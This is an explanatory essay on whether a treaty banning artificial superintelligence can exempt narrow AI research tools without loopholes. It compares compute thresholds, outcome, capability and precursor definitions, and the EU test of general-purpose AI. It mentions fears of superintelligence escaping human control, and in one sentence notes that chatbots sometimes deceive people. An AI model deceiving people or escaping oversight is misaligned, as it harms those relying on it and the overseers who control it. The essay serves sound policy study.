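# Writing a treaty exemption for narrow AI research tools: can the loopholes be closed?

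## What the exemption is for and who has proposed one

A treaty exemption for narrow AI research tools would let scientists keep building and using certain specialised AI systems under an agreement that otherwise halts or limits AI development. Lawyers also call such an exemption a carve-out. No such agreement is in force, but several groups have drafted or called for one, and most of them want to keep some AI available for medicine and science.

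The prohibition targets artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Its advocates fear that such a system would escape human control and that humanity could die out as a result. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on developing ASI until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports going ahead.

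### Basic terms

An AI system learns a task from data instead of following instructions that a programmer wrote. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, distinguishes narrow AI from general AI. Narrow AI is trained for one task or a small set of tasks and needs retraining before it can do anything else. A chess program, for example, may play moves that no human could foresee, but it can only play chess. General AI can handle many unrelated tasks, including some that it wasn't trained for. ChatGPT is general AI in this sense, because it can draft a letter, debug a program and describe a photograph.

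Training is the process that gives a system its abilities. Most modern AI consists of neural networks, and a neural network is essentially a huge set of numbers called weights. To train a network to recognise dogs in a phone's photo library, engineers feed in a labelled picture, check how much probability the network gave to the right label, and adjust the weights so that the next answer is slightly better. Computers repeat these steps an enormous number of times. Post-training is further training of a model that has already been through the main process. To make a chatbot, for example, developers take a model that has only learned to continue text and train it further, using human ratings to reward helpful answers. Inference means running the finished model without changing it, which happens every time someone types a question into a chatbot.

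Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Aguirre puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. He says that if everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without stopping, matching the total for a model of that class would take around a billion years.

Treaty drafters like compute as a measure because it depends on expensive chips that inspectors can find and count, but it is only a rough guide to what a system can do. Aguirre points out that newer reasoning models improve when they use more computation on each answer, and a limit on training does not restrict that. Post-training creates another problem, because a company can train a general model further on chemistry papers and sell it as a chemistry tool even though it keeps most of its general abilities.

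### Two meanings of augmentation

People in this debate use "augmentation" to mean two things. One is research assistance, meaning AI that speeds up the work of human scientists. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that better nuclear physics does not require an AI nuclear physicist. The world already has human ones, and Aguirre would give them, along with biologists and chemists, powerful tools. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, is one of Aguirre's examples of narrow AI and probably the best-known tool of this kind.

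The other is human enhancement, in which AI helps develop ways to raise human intelligence. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a call for collaborators on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gathers literature on several routes. Some involve selecting embryos or editing the genes a child inherits. Others would edit genes in an adult's brain or connect the brain to a computer. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* also covers brain emulation, which means simulating a brain in software that researchers could copy, inspect and tweak. A narrow AI tool might predict how a gene variant affects brain development or decode the signals from an implanted electrode.

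A drafter has to keep "helping human researchers" separate from human enhancement, because human enhancement is mostly biology, whereas research can be on any subject. The first category covers an engineer looking for a better way to train AI as well as an oncologist. A clause that permits research assistance must therefore exclude AI research, or it will permit tools for building what the treaty forbids.

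A drafter who wanted to allow brain emulation would have to say so in the treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also on the book's website, defines AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning. A working emulation of a human brain would clearly fit that definition, and it would be about as general as a system can be. The problem is not urgent, because according to the *Overview*, scientists partly understand the processes in a neuron that take less than a second but know little about those that take more than five seconds, and thinking depends on the slower ones.

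### Why some advocates of a halt want smarter humans

The people who want to exempt enhancement tools are mostly people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder, and Nate Soares, its president, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both think that humans with their current abilities will not solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system that reliably has the goals its makers intend. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* quotes Yudkowsky as no longer believing that present civilisation would solve it even with 30 to 50 years of hard work: "You'd need intelligence augmentation first."

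Yudkowsky and Soares give their reasons in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the book's online supplement. They think the problem of aligning superintelligence is solvable in principle, but that researchers are so far from solving it that feeling sure of a solution is poor evidence of having one. They compare this to alchemists, who could not tell a feeling of great insight from actual knowledge of how to make gold. Scientists usually survive this sort of mistake, learn from the results and try again, but in their view a mistake in aligning superintelligence would leave nobody alive to do so.

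They think AI could not do the research instead, because an AI that could solve a deep problem on which the best humans are stuck would have to be smart enough to be dangerous. Researchers also lack a stock of known right answers on which to train a narrow alignment system, and any way to check whether its proposals are safe. If they are right, an exemption written to allow a narrow AI alignment researcher would permit something that nobody knows how to build.

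Humans, by contrast, come "pre-aligned", since a modestly smarter person would have the same brain architecture and basic emotions as everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they do not. They cite Einstein as evidence that minds can sometimes do this, because he reached general relativity by thinking hard about faint hints in the data, decades before satellite clocks could confirm it. The call for collaborators adds that even if smarter people failed at alignment, they might write better treaties, and faster human science would leave less reason to rush toward superhuman AI.

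The enhancement plan depends little on AI tools. The supplement mentions them in one sentence: "Carefully targeted biotech-focused AI might also help accelerate the work." Yudkowsky and Soares don't estimate how likely that is, and they call the whole plan very uncertain. Their strategy is a reason for an exemption, but it could go ahead more slowly without one.

One commenter on *New cause area*, a forum post proposing intelligence amplification as a cause for philanthropists, objects that if human-level general AI arrives within 15 years, human intelligence will lag behind just when it matters. An edited embryo takes a couple of decades to become a researcher, so this is a serious objection to enhancement as a substitute for a halt. It has less force against Yudkowsky and Soares, who agree that enhancement would take years or decades. They say that it cannot run alongside a race to superintelligence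 and that shutting down the AI companies comes first.

In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt (2025) gives a more general defence of human intelligence amplification (HIA). Making people less smart would surely not lower the risk of extinction, tsvibt argues, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence happened to be the best one, so raising it probably helps. tsvibt also openly cites deference to Yudkowsky as a reason for this view. The argument puts some burden on opponents, but tsvibt passes quickly over the obvious worry that smarter people would also be better at improving AI algorithms, and every such improvement makes a halt harder to maintain. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people may reasonably fear a power grab by an enhanced group. They would address this fear with slow enhancement, visibly altruistic candidates and well-designed institutions, and they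 do not claim that this would be easy.

### Who would permit what

Yudkowsky (2023) proposed an early version of the exemption in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a March 2023 article in *TIME* magazine that called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. A single exception might cover AI trained solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet, and not to the point where it starts "talking or planning". But if the exception complicated matters even remotely, Yudkowsky would "immediately jettison that proposal" and shut everything down. The exception limits an AI's purpose, training data and abilities, and an inspector could check some of these limits much more easily than others.

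MIRI's draft agreement, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, would allow more. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, supervise those between 10^22 and 10^24, and restrict research that advances toward ASI. People could keep using today's AI, and an international technical body could authorise some specialised training runs. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft lists medical diagnosis, industrial automation and scientific discovery among the permitted narrow applications, and the last of these is far broader than anything in Yudkowsky's 2023 sentence.

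Aguirre would permit even more. He wants governments to "close the gates" to AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. They would do this by tracking computing power, capping its use in both training and operation, imposing strict liability on the makers of the most dangerous systems, and regulating the rest according to risk. Anything short of that combination, including general systems at roughly human level, could count as what he calls Tool AI, provided that humans can control it. Aguirre and MIRI both speak of keeping useful tools, but a clause that exempted only narrow AI would forbid much of what Aguirre hopes to see built. He concedes that cures for disease would come later than with superhuman AI, and writes, "This is a real cost."

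The two camps also disagree about human enhancement. Aguirre lists human bioengineering and eugenics, along with weapons of mass destruction, among the things humanity has rightly decided not to do. Yudkowsky and Soares want people to fund research on germline engineering. They say they can still agree on a halt with anyone who dislikes the idea. That seems true, but it is less clearly true of an exemption, which has to name the work it permits. A clause that singled out tools for raising human intelligence would bring the disagreement into the treaty negotiations. A clause for biomedical research in general might allow the same tools with less argument, but it would be a broader exemption.

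Miotti (2026), head of the campaign group ControlAI, focuses on the ban in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urging governments to act now and not wait for another warning shot. A law against superintelligence alone would need no exemption for a protein model, since nobody would mistake one for the other. An exemption becomes necessary when a ban covers earlier steps, such as large training runs, which a harmless system might also require.

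Others would slow or steer frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, without stopping it. Scher and colleagues list several such rival plans, including tight regulation with licences for developers and a single joint project run by the world's governments. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines an agreement in which states cap training compute and raise the cap in steps as they meet agreed conditions. Under such a scheme, much general AI stays legal, and an exemption matters only for tools that need more compute than the current cap allows. A badly worded exemption would also do its damage more slowly, or at least add less to what the treaty already permits.

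Some people, including some who support a halt, doubt that law can draw a line between narrow tools and dangerous AI. Yudkowsky's readiness to drop the biology exception is a version of this doubt. An exemption may be worse than none if nobody can check compliance, and Scher (2025), presenting MIRI's treaty plan in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledged that inspectors would have trouble telling benign AI from dangerous AI.

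### Loopholes, errors and two standards of success

A loophole lets someone obey the text of a treaty while advancing what the treaty was meant to stop. Suppose a treaty exempted any AI that its makers train on a single task. ChatGPT's makers could then have legally trained its underlying model, because a language model's main training is a single task, predicting the next word. Aguirre notes that some people have called language models narrow for this reason, but he thinks the label is misleading because predicting text well takes so many different abilities that the result is a general system.

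Finke argues that a cap on training compute will not by itself pause AI, even if the cap is below what companies commonly use, because better data and algorithms keep increasing what a given amount of compute can achieve. A laboratory could keep improving its algorithms under the cap without breaking any rule, unless the treaty also restricts research, as MIRI's draft would.

Cheating, unlike using a loophole, violates the treaty's text. If a state trains a forbidden model in a hidden data centre, the remedy is better inspection. A state could also withdraw openly. MIRI's draft would allow this after twelve months' notice, while Finke suggests four. Withdrawal can itself be disputed. North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise that exit as legitimate. Better wording of an exemption would do little about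 cheating or withdrawal, but it can do a great deal about loopholes, which companies will certainly look for. Finke expects firms with money at stake to work hard to meet any condition for relaxing a cap, whatever the condition's intent. An exemption would offer them a similar benefit from the first day.

Any wording of the exemption can wrongly permit a system that serves the prohibited end, such as a general model sold as a chemistry assistant, or wrongly ban a harmless and useful one, such as a model of gene regulation that needs more compute than the limit allows. Tightening the text usually makes the first error less likely and the second more likely. Scher and colleagues lean toward strictness, arguing that thresholds set too high could be catastrophic. That is the natural choice for anyone who expects ASI to cause extinction, though the enhancement strategy complicates it a little.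 If the way out of the halt is to make humans smarter, wrongly banning a biology tool also prolongs the halt, which gives it more time to fail.

The strictest standard of success would be wording with no loopholes. The text would have to separate narrow from general correctly for every system anyone might build, including kinds nobody has thought of yet, while well-funded engineers searched for gaps. This is hard partly because, as Finke points out, conditions that track the real risk tend to be difficult to verify. Finke is writing about when to relax a treaty, but the point also applies to exemptions. A limit such as "below 10^24 FLOP" is easy to check but is a poor measure of generality. A condition such as "incapable of general reasoning" addresses generality directly, but parties could argue endlessly over whether a system meets it.

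A more modest standard assumes that loopholes will exist and requires them to be slow to exploit, visible and closable. These requirements depend on one another, because inspectors must notice a loophole and the parties must amend the rule before anyone can use it to do serious harm. If noticing takes six months and amending takes another three, the treaty survives a loophole that takes a laboratory two years to exploit, but not one that takes six months.

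Closing a loophole must also stop the harm. A rule change can shut down an ongoing training run, but it cannot recall a model whose weights are already on the internet or make researchers forget a better algorithm. Aguirre warns that once weights are public, anyone can strip out the safeguards. For loopholes that lead to irreversible results like these, the modest standard is nearly as demanding as the strict one.

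## Saying what the treaty prohibits

An exemption removes something from a prohibition, so its scope is unclear until the treaty clearly defines what it prohibits. If lawyers can read the ban in two ways, each reading gives a different exemption, and a company will argue for the one that suits its product.

The ordinary meaning of "superintelligence" will not settle what a treaty prohibits, especially in the United States. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*. In December, Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported that some agencies still used the old term. Under the new usage, a ban on superintelligence would cover even spellcheckers,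 so a treaty has to supply its own definition. Drafters have tried defining the target by the outcome it could cause, by its capabilities, and by a precursor to it, such as a large training run.

### Defining the target by outcome

In Article II of MIRI's draft agreement, Scher and colleagues define ASI by the outcome they fear. They count any AI with cognitive performance so far above the human level that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Because the definition mentions no architecture or training method, nobody can escape it by inventing a new kind of AI. It also doesn't cover narrow research tools, since a program that predicts protein shapes cannot plan anything.

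In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, the lawyer Katalina Hernandez (2025) argues that defining a ban by outcome fails as law. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that equals humans at most cognitive work.) A rule that prohibits whatever leads to human extinction cannot apply until the harm has happened, when nobody would be left to enforce it.

MIRI's use of "could" partly answers Hernandez's objection, because a system has a capacity before anyone uses it. A state could in principle challenge a model on the day its training ends. But the objection still holds as a matter of evidence, because the state would have to show that the model was able to destroy humanity. Short of a demonstration, it could only extrapolate from smaller tests, and the developer would dispute every step of the extrapolation.

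The drafters avoid the problem with a presumption. AI development that breaks the agreement's limits without the technical body's explicit authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Article I already forbids states to seek ASI, so an inspector only has to show the size of the training run and that it was not authorised.

The presumption applies only if both conditions hold, so a laboratory that stays under the limits does not trigger it, whatever it is building. If the laboratory has found a way to reach ASI with little compute, its accusers must rely instead on the outcome definition, on the draft's separate restrictions on research, or on the promise in Article I not to permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI". That last phrase is no clearer than the definition of ASI.

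Authorisation also cancels the presumption. Suppose the technical body approves a large run because the developer describes the model as a chemistry tool, but the run produces a general system. A state that objects can no longer rely on the ban on unauthorised runs, which is the easiest part of the ban to enforce, and must again prove what the model could do to humanity. The technical body could withdraw its approval, but the model's weights would already exist.

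The presumption also applies to harmless tools. A biologist who trains a protein model over the limit without asking first is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, and the clause offers no way to rebut this by showing what the model does.

The draft's definition of AI doesn't exclude narrow research tools either. Scher and colleagues adapted it from Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act and concede that it may be too broad, because it should leave out plainly safe software such as spellcheckers and image recognition. They kept it broad because a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to race ahead with another method. That seems sensible, but the treaty must then rely on its compute limits and the exemption to separate harmless software from the rest.

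### Defining it by capability

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders (I-VT) and Representative Greg Casar (D-TX) introduced a bill that defines what it prohibits mostly by capabilities. It would ban ASI in the United States and make an international ban an aim of American foreign policy. Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) considers the bill unlikely to pass in the present Congress, but it is one of the few attempts to write a superintelligence ban into legislation.

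The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines ASI in two ways. One is an outcome definition much like MIRI's, except that disempowering humanity is enough, as is overthrowing or undermining the US government. The other covers a system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that "can easily be modified to exhibit" such capabilities.

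Matching humans is a much lower bar than most people mean by "superintelligence" and is closer to the usual meaning of AGI. The bill itself may set a higher bar. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's text as covering a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. If that paraphrase is exact, a system that equals people at many things and surpasses them at a few would be ASI under the summary but not prohibited by that part of the bill. Neither version specifies whether "human" means an average person or an expert, or how to count domains.

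The words about easy modification matter most for an exemption. A company might take a general model, block every question that does not concern chemistry, and sell the result as a narrow tool. A definition based only on the product's behavior would allow that tool, but this definition would not if the block is easy to remove and the underlying model meets the human standard. A protein predictor is different because making it general would essentially require training a new system.

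"Easily" is still a weak basis for a prison sentence of up to 20 years, because it doesn't specify who would be modifying the model or with what resources. What counts as easy also changes over time. If someone publishes an easy method for turning specialised models into general ones, a lawful tool could become unlawful even though its owner has done nothing to it. A treaty could set a budget for the modification, in money or in compute, and require tools to be tested against it.

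The summary contains no exclusion for narrow systems. The capability definition makes one almost unnecessary, since a system that does a single task does not match humans across a broad range of tasks. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). However, a sponsor's remarks would offer little protection in court, and other parts of the bill could apply to a narrow tool.

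Congressional drafters know how to write such an exclusion. A draft on chatbots from Sen. Blackburn's office excludes services that give only "contextualized replies" and cannot respond on topics outside "a narrow specified purpose". That may be good enough for consumer protection, but in an ASI treaty it would exempt the blocked chemistry model, because it depends on what the service will answer rather than what the model can do.

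### Defining it by precursor

Hernandez would prohibit precursors, such as an AI's capacity to replicate autonomously, acquire resources at scale or deceive systematically, though she mentions these only as illustrations. She would attach strict liability to precursors, so an offender would be liable even without bad intent or carelessness. European data protection law already lets regulators fine a company for inadequate security, whether or not anyone has intentionally breached it. US export-control law makes it an offence to supply restricted software without a licence, whatever the supplier intended.

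She wants precise prohibitions because she has watched companies work around vague ones. Multinationals avoid as much tax as the law allows, perhaps 80 per cent by her rough estimate. She thinks society can tolerate that, but not an AGI ban that is 80 per cent avoided. She expects legislators to copy the European Union's AI Act, which forbids companies to market or use certain systems but lets them build those systems in-house, and relies mainly on fines that a rich company can treat as a cost of doing business.

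She models her approach on nuclear law, citing its thresholds of 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms a distance of 300 kilometres. These are less like treaty bans than she suggests, because the International Atomic Energy Agency uses the two material quantities to plan its inspections, and the missile figures come from an export-control arrangement that is not a treaty. They do show that governments can work with a number as a proxy for danger.

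Under strict liability, a laboratory that honestly believed its tool was narrow would still be liable if it was wrong. An exemption would therefore have to let it find out before starting work whether its tool qualified. The laboratory could find out through prior authorisation of the kind MIRI proposes, but not from a phrase such as "narrow AI for scientific research".

The precursor legislators use is training compute, which Hernandez regards as a blunt proxy. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of an "advanced artificial intelligence system" to take part in testing by the Department of Energy. It would forbid anyone to deploy such a system without doing so and fine violators at least $1 million a day, but it would not ban anything outright. According to the bill-tracking site Congress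 Docket, the term covers any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Secretary of Energy may replace that definition by rule, with Congress's approval.

Hawley and Blumenthal define superintelligence separately, by capabilities that include long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance. Officials would use this definition when advising Congress on whether superintelligence is likely to arise, where its vagueness would do little harm. No developer's duty depends on it, and fines are tied to a number instead. A treaty could likewise state its purpose in terms of ASI and use measurable precursors for its prohibitions.

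Sanders and Casar's bill also uses a compute threshold. Stan reports that it would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new federal department has staff and rules. The thresholds in the three texts, including MIRI's ban above 10^24, differ by up to a factor of a hundred.

The bill also prohibits a second kind of precursor. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), the critic Del Schlangen explains that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system showing even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The bill defines this as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six examples, beginning with the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors say today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, so Schlangen concludes that the bill would outlaw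 what frontier laboratories already develop. The inference looks sound, though supporters of a halt may not regard it as a criticism.

A worse problem for research tools is that a system can have one of these traits without being general. Roll Call's list includes the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A narrow model that predicts which molecules are toxic could do that without being a step toward superintelligence. There may be good reasons to control such a model, but they belong to weapons policy. If a treaty used the same list, its exemption would have to specify whether narrow biology tools with a dangerous use are permitted. Otherwise, whether a good deal of medical research is allowed would depend on how "uplift" is interpreted.

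### How sharp the line should be

One commenter on Hernandez's post pointed out that most proposals for a ban already rely on training compute or restrictions on chips. She granted that her claim had probably been too broad and said she had campaigners' language in mind. Another commenter noted that Americans campaigned for an "assault weapons ban" and left the details to the statute. Hernandez replied that the statute did contain details, including named models and magazines of more than ten rounds.

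A third commenter thought those details were the problem. Much of the law concerned how military a gun looked, while more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal, and the commenter believed the law largely failed to reduce gun violence. A precise rule can still cover the wrong things. In the commenter's AI example, university researchers could add reasoning to an existing model for less than $5,000 about four months after OpenAI announced o1-preview, an early reasoning model. A threshold on large training runs would not have stopped them.

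This commenter proposed instead that the United States and China publish a long list of forbidden activities, backed by military force, and add that any new route to superintelligence is also forbidden. Hernandez doubted that governments would hold firm. People who worked on a voluntary European code for AI developers had told her that the companies kept weakening it. Whatever the final wording, a laboratory's lawyers will look for a way around it.

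A commenter who works in Tokyo made the best case for deliberate vagueness. Japan's tax authority is ambiguous about exactly what it prohibits, and decides for itself when a scheme that violates the spirit of the law also violates the law. It also publishes answers to companies' questions. Honest taxpayers can generally rely on these answers, but the authority is not bound by them if someone exploits a gap in bad faith. An AI authority could treat applicants for an exemption the same way, and few companies would then want to test the exemption's limits.

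Hernandez answered that companies would move their riskiest work to places with laxer rules, and that from a European position she could not see the method working without strict liability. The method is also harder to use in a treaty. A tax office has authority over taxpayers, but in MIRI's draft the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, so a discretionary ruling against an American or Chinese laboratory would stand only if that laboratory's own government let it. A sharp line is therefore more useful, because other governments can see when one of them ignores it.

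One commenter proposed defining AGI as everything except a "Verifiably Incapable System". A system could qualify as incapable if its training data were too narrow to be dangerous, such as protein structures, if the compute used for its reinforcement learning were capped, or if a single governing body approved it. Someone objected that by this reasoning a glass of tap water is a nuclear weapon. The reply was that physicists can work out a critical mass safely, but nobody knows the equivalent for AI.

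That reply is somewhat persuasive for large training runs, and MIRI's presumption already works roughly this way above its limits. Applied to all software, the proposal would be absurd. It also shifts all the difficulty to the exemption, because a ban on everything is unambiguous and the list of exceptions then determines what is legal.

### General-purpose AI as a legal target

Legal scholars have a different reason for doubting that a law can usefully target general AI. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue that one law can address task-specific systems such as those that screen job applicants, borrowers or tenants, because they all help someone make decisions about people and so raise similar worries about fairness and transparency. A general-purpose model might screen tenants, write children's stories and debug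 code. These uses carry very different risks and share little beyond the model's technical properties, such as its size and training compute. Those properties are easy for regulators to measure but are often poor proxies for the harms. The paper recommends regulating uses and impacts instead.

Half of this argument does not apply to a treaty against ASI. Wang and colleagues are concerned with many harms, so they find no single objective that would justify a rule about the model itself. A halt has a single objective, and the danger it addresses may arise while a developer is training or testing the model, before there is any use to regulate. A treaty that banned only certain uses would also leave the weights with someone who could put them to another use at any time.

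The other half still applies, because compute is a poor proxy for the danger of ASI too. An exemption is partly meant to correct the errors this proxy produces.

The paper is more encouraging about the exemption itself. A task-specific system has an intended task that its developers can express in training data, so inspectors would have something definite to examine. Wang and colleagues also argue that a general-purpose model is still general-purpose after a developer fine-tunes it for a single prediction task, because it keeps the internal representation that supports its other abilities. That is a good reason to keep something like the Sanders-Casar wording on easy modification, and to make any permission depend on a product's underlying model as well as its purpose.

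### Three systems under each definition

The definitions classify real kinds of systems quite differently. The table covers the case where someone wants to develop each system after the ban takes effect and no exemption applies.

| Definition | Protein-structure predictor | Chatbot | Coding assistant built on a general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome, as in Article II of Scher and colleagues | Permitted | Probably permitted | Probably permitted |
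| Capability, as in the summary by Sanders and Casar | Permitted | Banned if it matches humans broadly | Banned if easily modified to do so |
| Listed precursor traits, as in the Sanders-Casar bill | Disputed | Probably banned | Probably banned |
| Compute above a set limit | Depends on size | Depends on size | Depends on size |

The outcome and capability definitions do not prohibit the protein-structure predictor. Its developers need an exemption from a compute limit if their training run exceeds the limit, and from the list of traits if a state argues that knowing a protein's shape helps someone design a toxin.

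Chatbots are the clearest target of the capability definition. The strongest current ones arguably match people across a broad range of tasks, so the summary's wording would probably ban systems already in everyday use. The "most domains" version leaves their makers more room to argue that these systems aren't covered. The list of traits also includes deceiving humans, which chatbots sometimes do. A new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, would exceed MIRI's limit and fall under the Sanders-Casar pause, but not under the Hawley-Blumenthal testing rules.

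The coding assistant is the hardest to classify, because its makers can truthfully say that it has one task. A company could build one on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, a general model that took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. Their draft would prohibit anyone from training an equivalent model from scratch, although both American bills would allow that amount of compute. Under the draft, people could keep using the existing model, and a company could train it further for programming with up to 10^23 FLOP. To use more, the company could apply for permission as the maker of a research tool. The technical body would then have to decide whether a system is narrow if its one task is writing software, including the software for training AI.

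## Finding a test for narrowness

A company can truthfully say that its coding assistant has one task, and OpenAI could say the same of ChatGPT, whose task is to answer messages. A test for narrowness has to distinguish both from a protein-structure predictor, and inspectors have to apply it to developers who badly want to pass. Existing law gives drafters little to copy. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) surveyed the European Union and nineteen other places outside the United States and China in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, and three-quarters of the binding instruments they found do not define general-purpose AI.

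Inspectors also need to know whether to test the model or the whole system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as the trained weights and their architecture, and a system as the model plus other parts such as the interface. The paper gives the example of Italy's data protection authority, which banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data OpenAI had used to train the underlying model. The service came back after OpenAI added some disclosures, though the data may still have been in the model. An inspector who tested a chemistry product with its filters on could similarly miss a problem that remained in the model, so it is safer to test the model itself.

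### Counting tasks

The simplest test would count the things a system can do and permit it if the count is low. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) shows that this is difficult because the count depends on how the system's use is described. Suppose a social media company uses a language model to translate messages. The use could be described as "social media", "translation" or "next-token prediction", which means guessing the next fragment of text. The model has a single task if the use is next-token prediction, but looks very general if the use is social media. Ordinary encryption software looks even more general under the social media description.

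A hostile state could use the same ambiguity to block a tool that ought to pass. A protein predictor has one task if the task is defined as predicting a protein's shape. But the state could count enzymes, antibodies and viral proteins as separate tasks, and continue dividing them until the tool had hundreds.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider two other ways of counting. A leaked document showed OpenAI and Microsoft measuring generality by revenue, but by that standard the software behind Google's advertising would probably be more general than a language model. They lean toward counting the functions that a system offers to outside users. That may suit their argument for building specialised systems, but it would fail badly in a treaty against ASI, because a chatbot can offer outsiders a single function that accepts any text and returns a reply. They concede that some functions are more general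 than others, which brings back the difficulty that counting was meant to remove.

A technical body could end the argument over descriptions by fixing a list of tasks in advance and counting how many a model can perform. The result would depend on who wrote the list. A tool that can do every chemistry task and nothing else scores 5 per cent if 50 of the 1,000 tasks are in chemistry, and 50 per cent if 500 are. States would certainly fight over the list, but they would have to settle it only once, before anyone knew exactly which products it would restrict.

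A count also produces a scale, and some researchers think generality should be measured on one. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Morris and colleagues recognised two levels of breadth, narrow and general, and that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this division and proposed five levels. An agent at the top level can do the whole range of human cognitive tasks. A scale describes something like a coding assistant more accurately, but the treaty's drafters must still decide which level is too high for the exemption.

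### The European Union's test

The EU has the only legal test of generality that regulators now enforce on a large scale. Its 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted systems by purpose, but *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023) pointed out that some systems have no specific purpose. The final Act defines a general-purpose model as one that has "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) concede that this definition gives developers no specific criteria. The Commission also thinks it infeasible to list every capability that would make a model general.

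As an indicator, the Commission instead presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (including speech and computer code) or turn text into images or video. The Commission gives language special weight because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other type of output brings so many abilities. Training a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data takes roughly 10^23 FLOP. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* (2025), the Commission's experts worked from eight reference models, whose training took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

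Inspectors could check both parts of the indicator from training records and a short demonstration. A protein-structure predictor outputs coordinates, so it passes whatever its size. A large coding assistant would be presumed general because code counts as text. Most supporters of a halt would be happy with both results.

However, the Commission allows exceptions in both directions, and most of its own examples depend on them. It describes eight models, each trained for one job with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. The indicator flags six of them, which transcribe speech, read text aloud, sharpen images, repair damaged images, generate songs and generate sound effects. It does not flag the other two, one that plays chess or video games and one that models weather or physical systems. The Commission picked these cases to illustrate exceptions, so six out of eight is not an error rate.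 But it exempts each of the six on the assumption that the model can "only competently perform a narrow set of tasks". In a disputed case, an inspector would therefore still have to interpret the vague phrase that the indicator was supposed to replace.

Vagueness does fairly little harm in the EU. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the guidelines are not binding and that officials will assess each case. A company whose model falls under the rules has to write documentation and publish a summary of its training data. Under an ASI treaty, misclassifying a model could close down a medical project or let a dangerous model through.

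Some features of the European test would let dangerous models through by design. The Act's definition leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, which is the stage that worries advocates of a halt. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the drafts, gives an earlier, lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP. The Commission explains in a footnote that its smaller reference models came from academic groups and nonprofits, which it considered unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. That is sensible in a law about commercial products, but a treaty could not assume that a university's model is harmless. A general system that acts in simulated worlds without producing language would also escape the indicator, so someone would have to notice it and argue for an exception.

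Errors in the other direction look more manageable. A model that writes plain-English reports on X-ray images would be presumed general until its makers showed that it could do little else. When the guidelines came out, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research group Epoch AI had counted at least 201 models at the relevant level of compute, and another 126 that might be over it. The number must be higher now, but an international office could probably examine a few hundred borderline models one at a time, which it could never do for all software.

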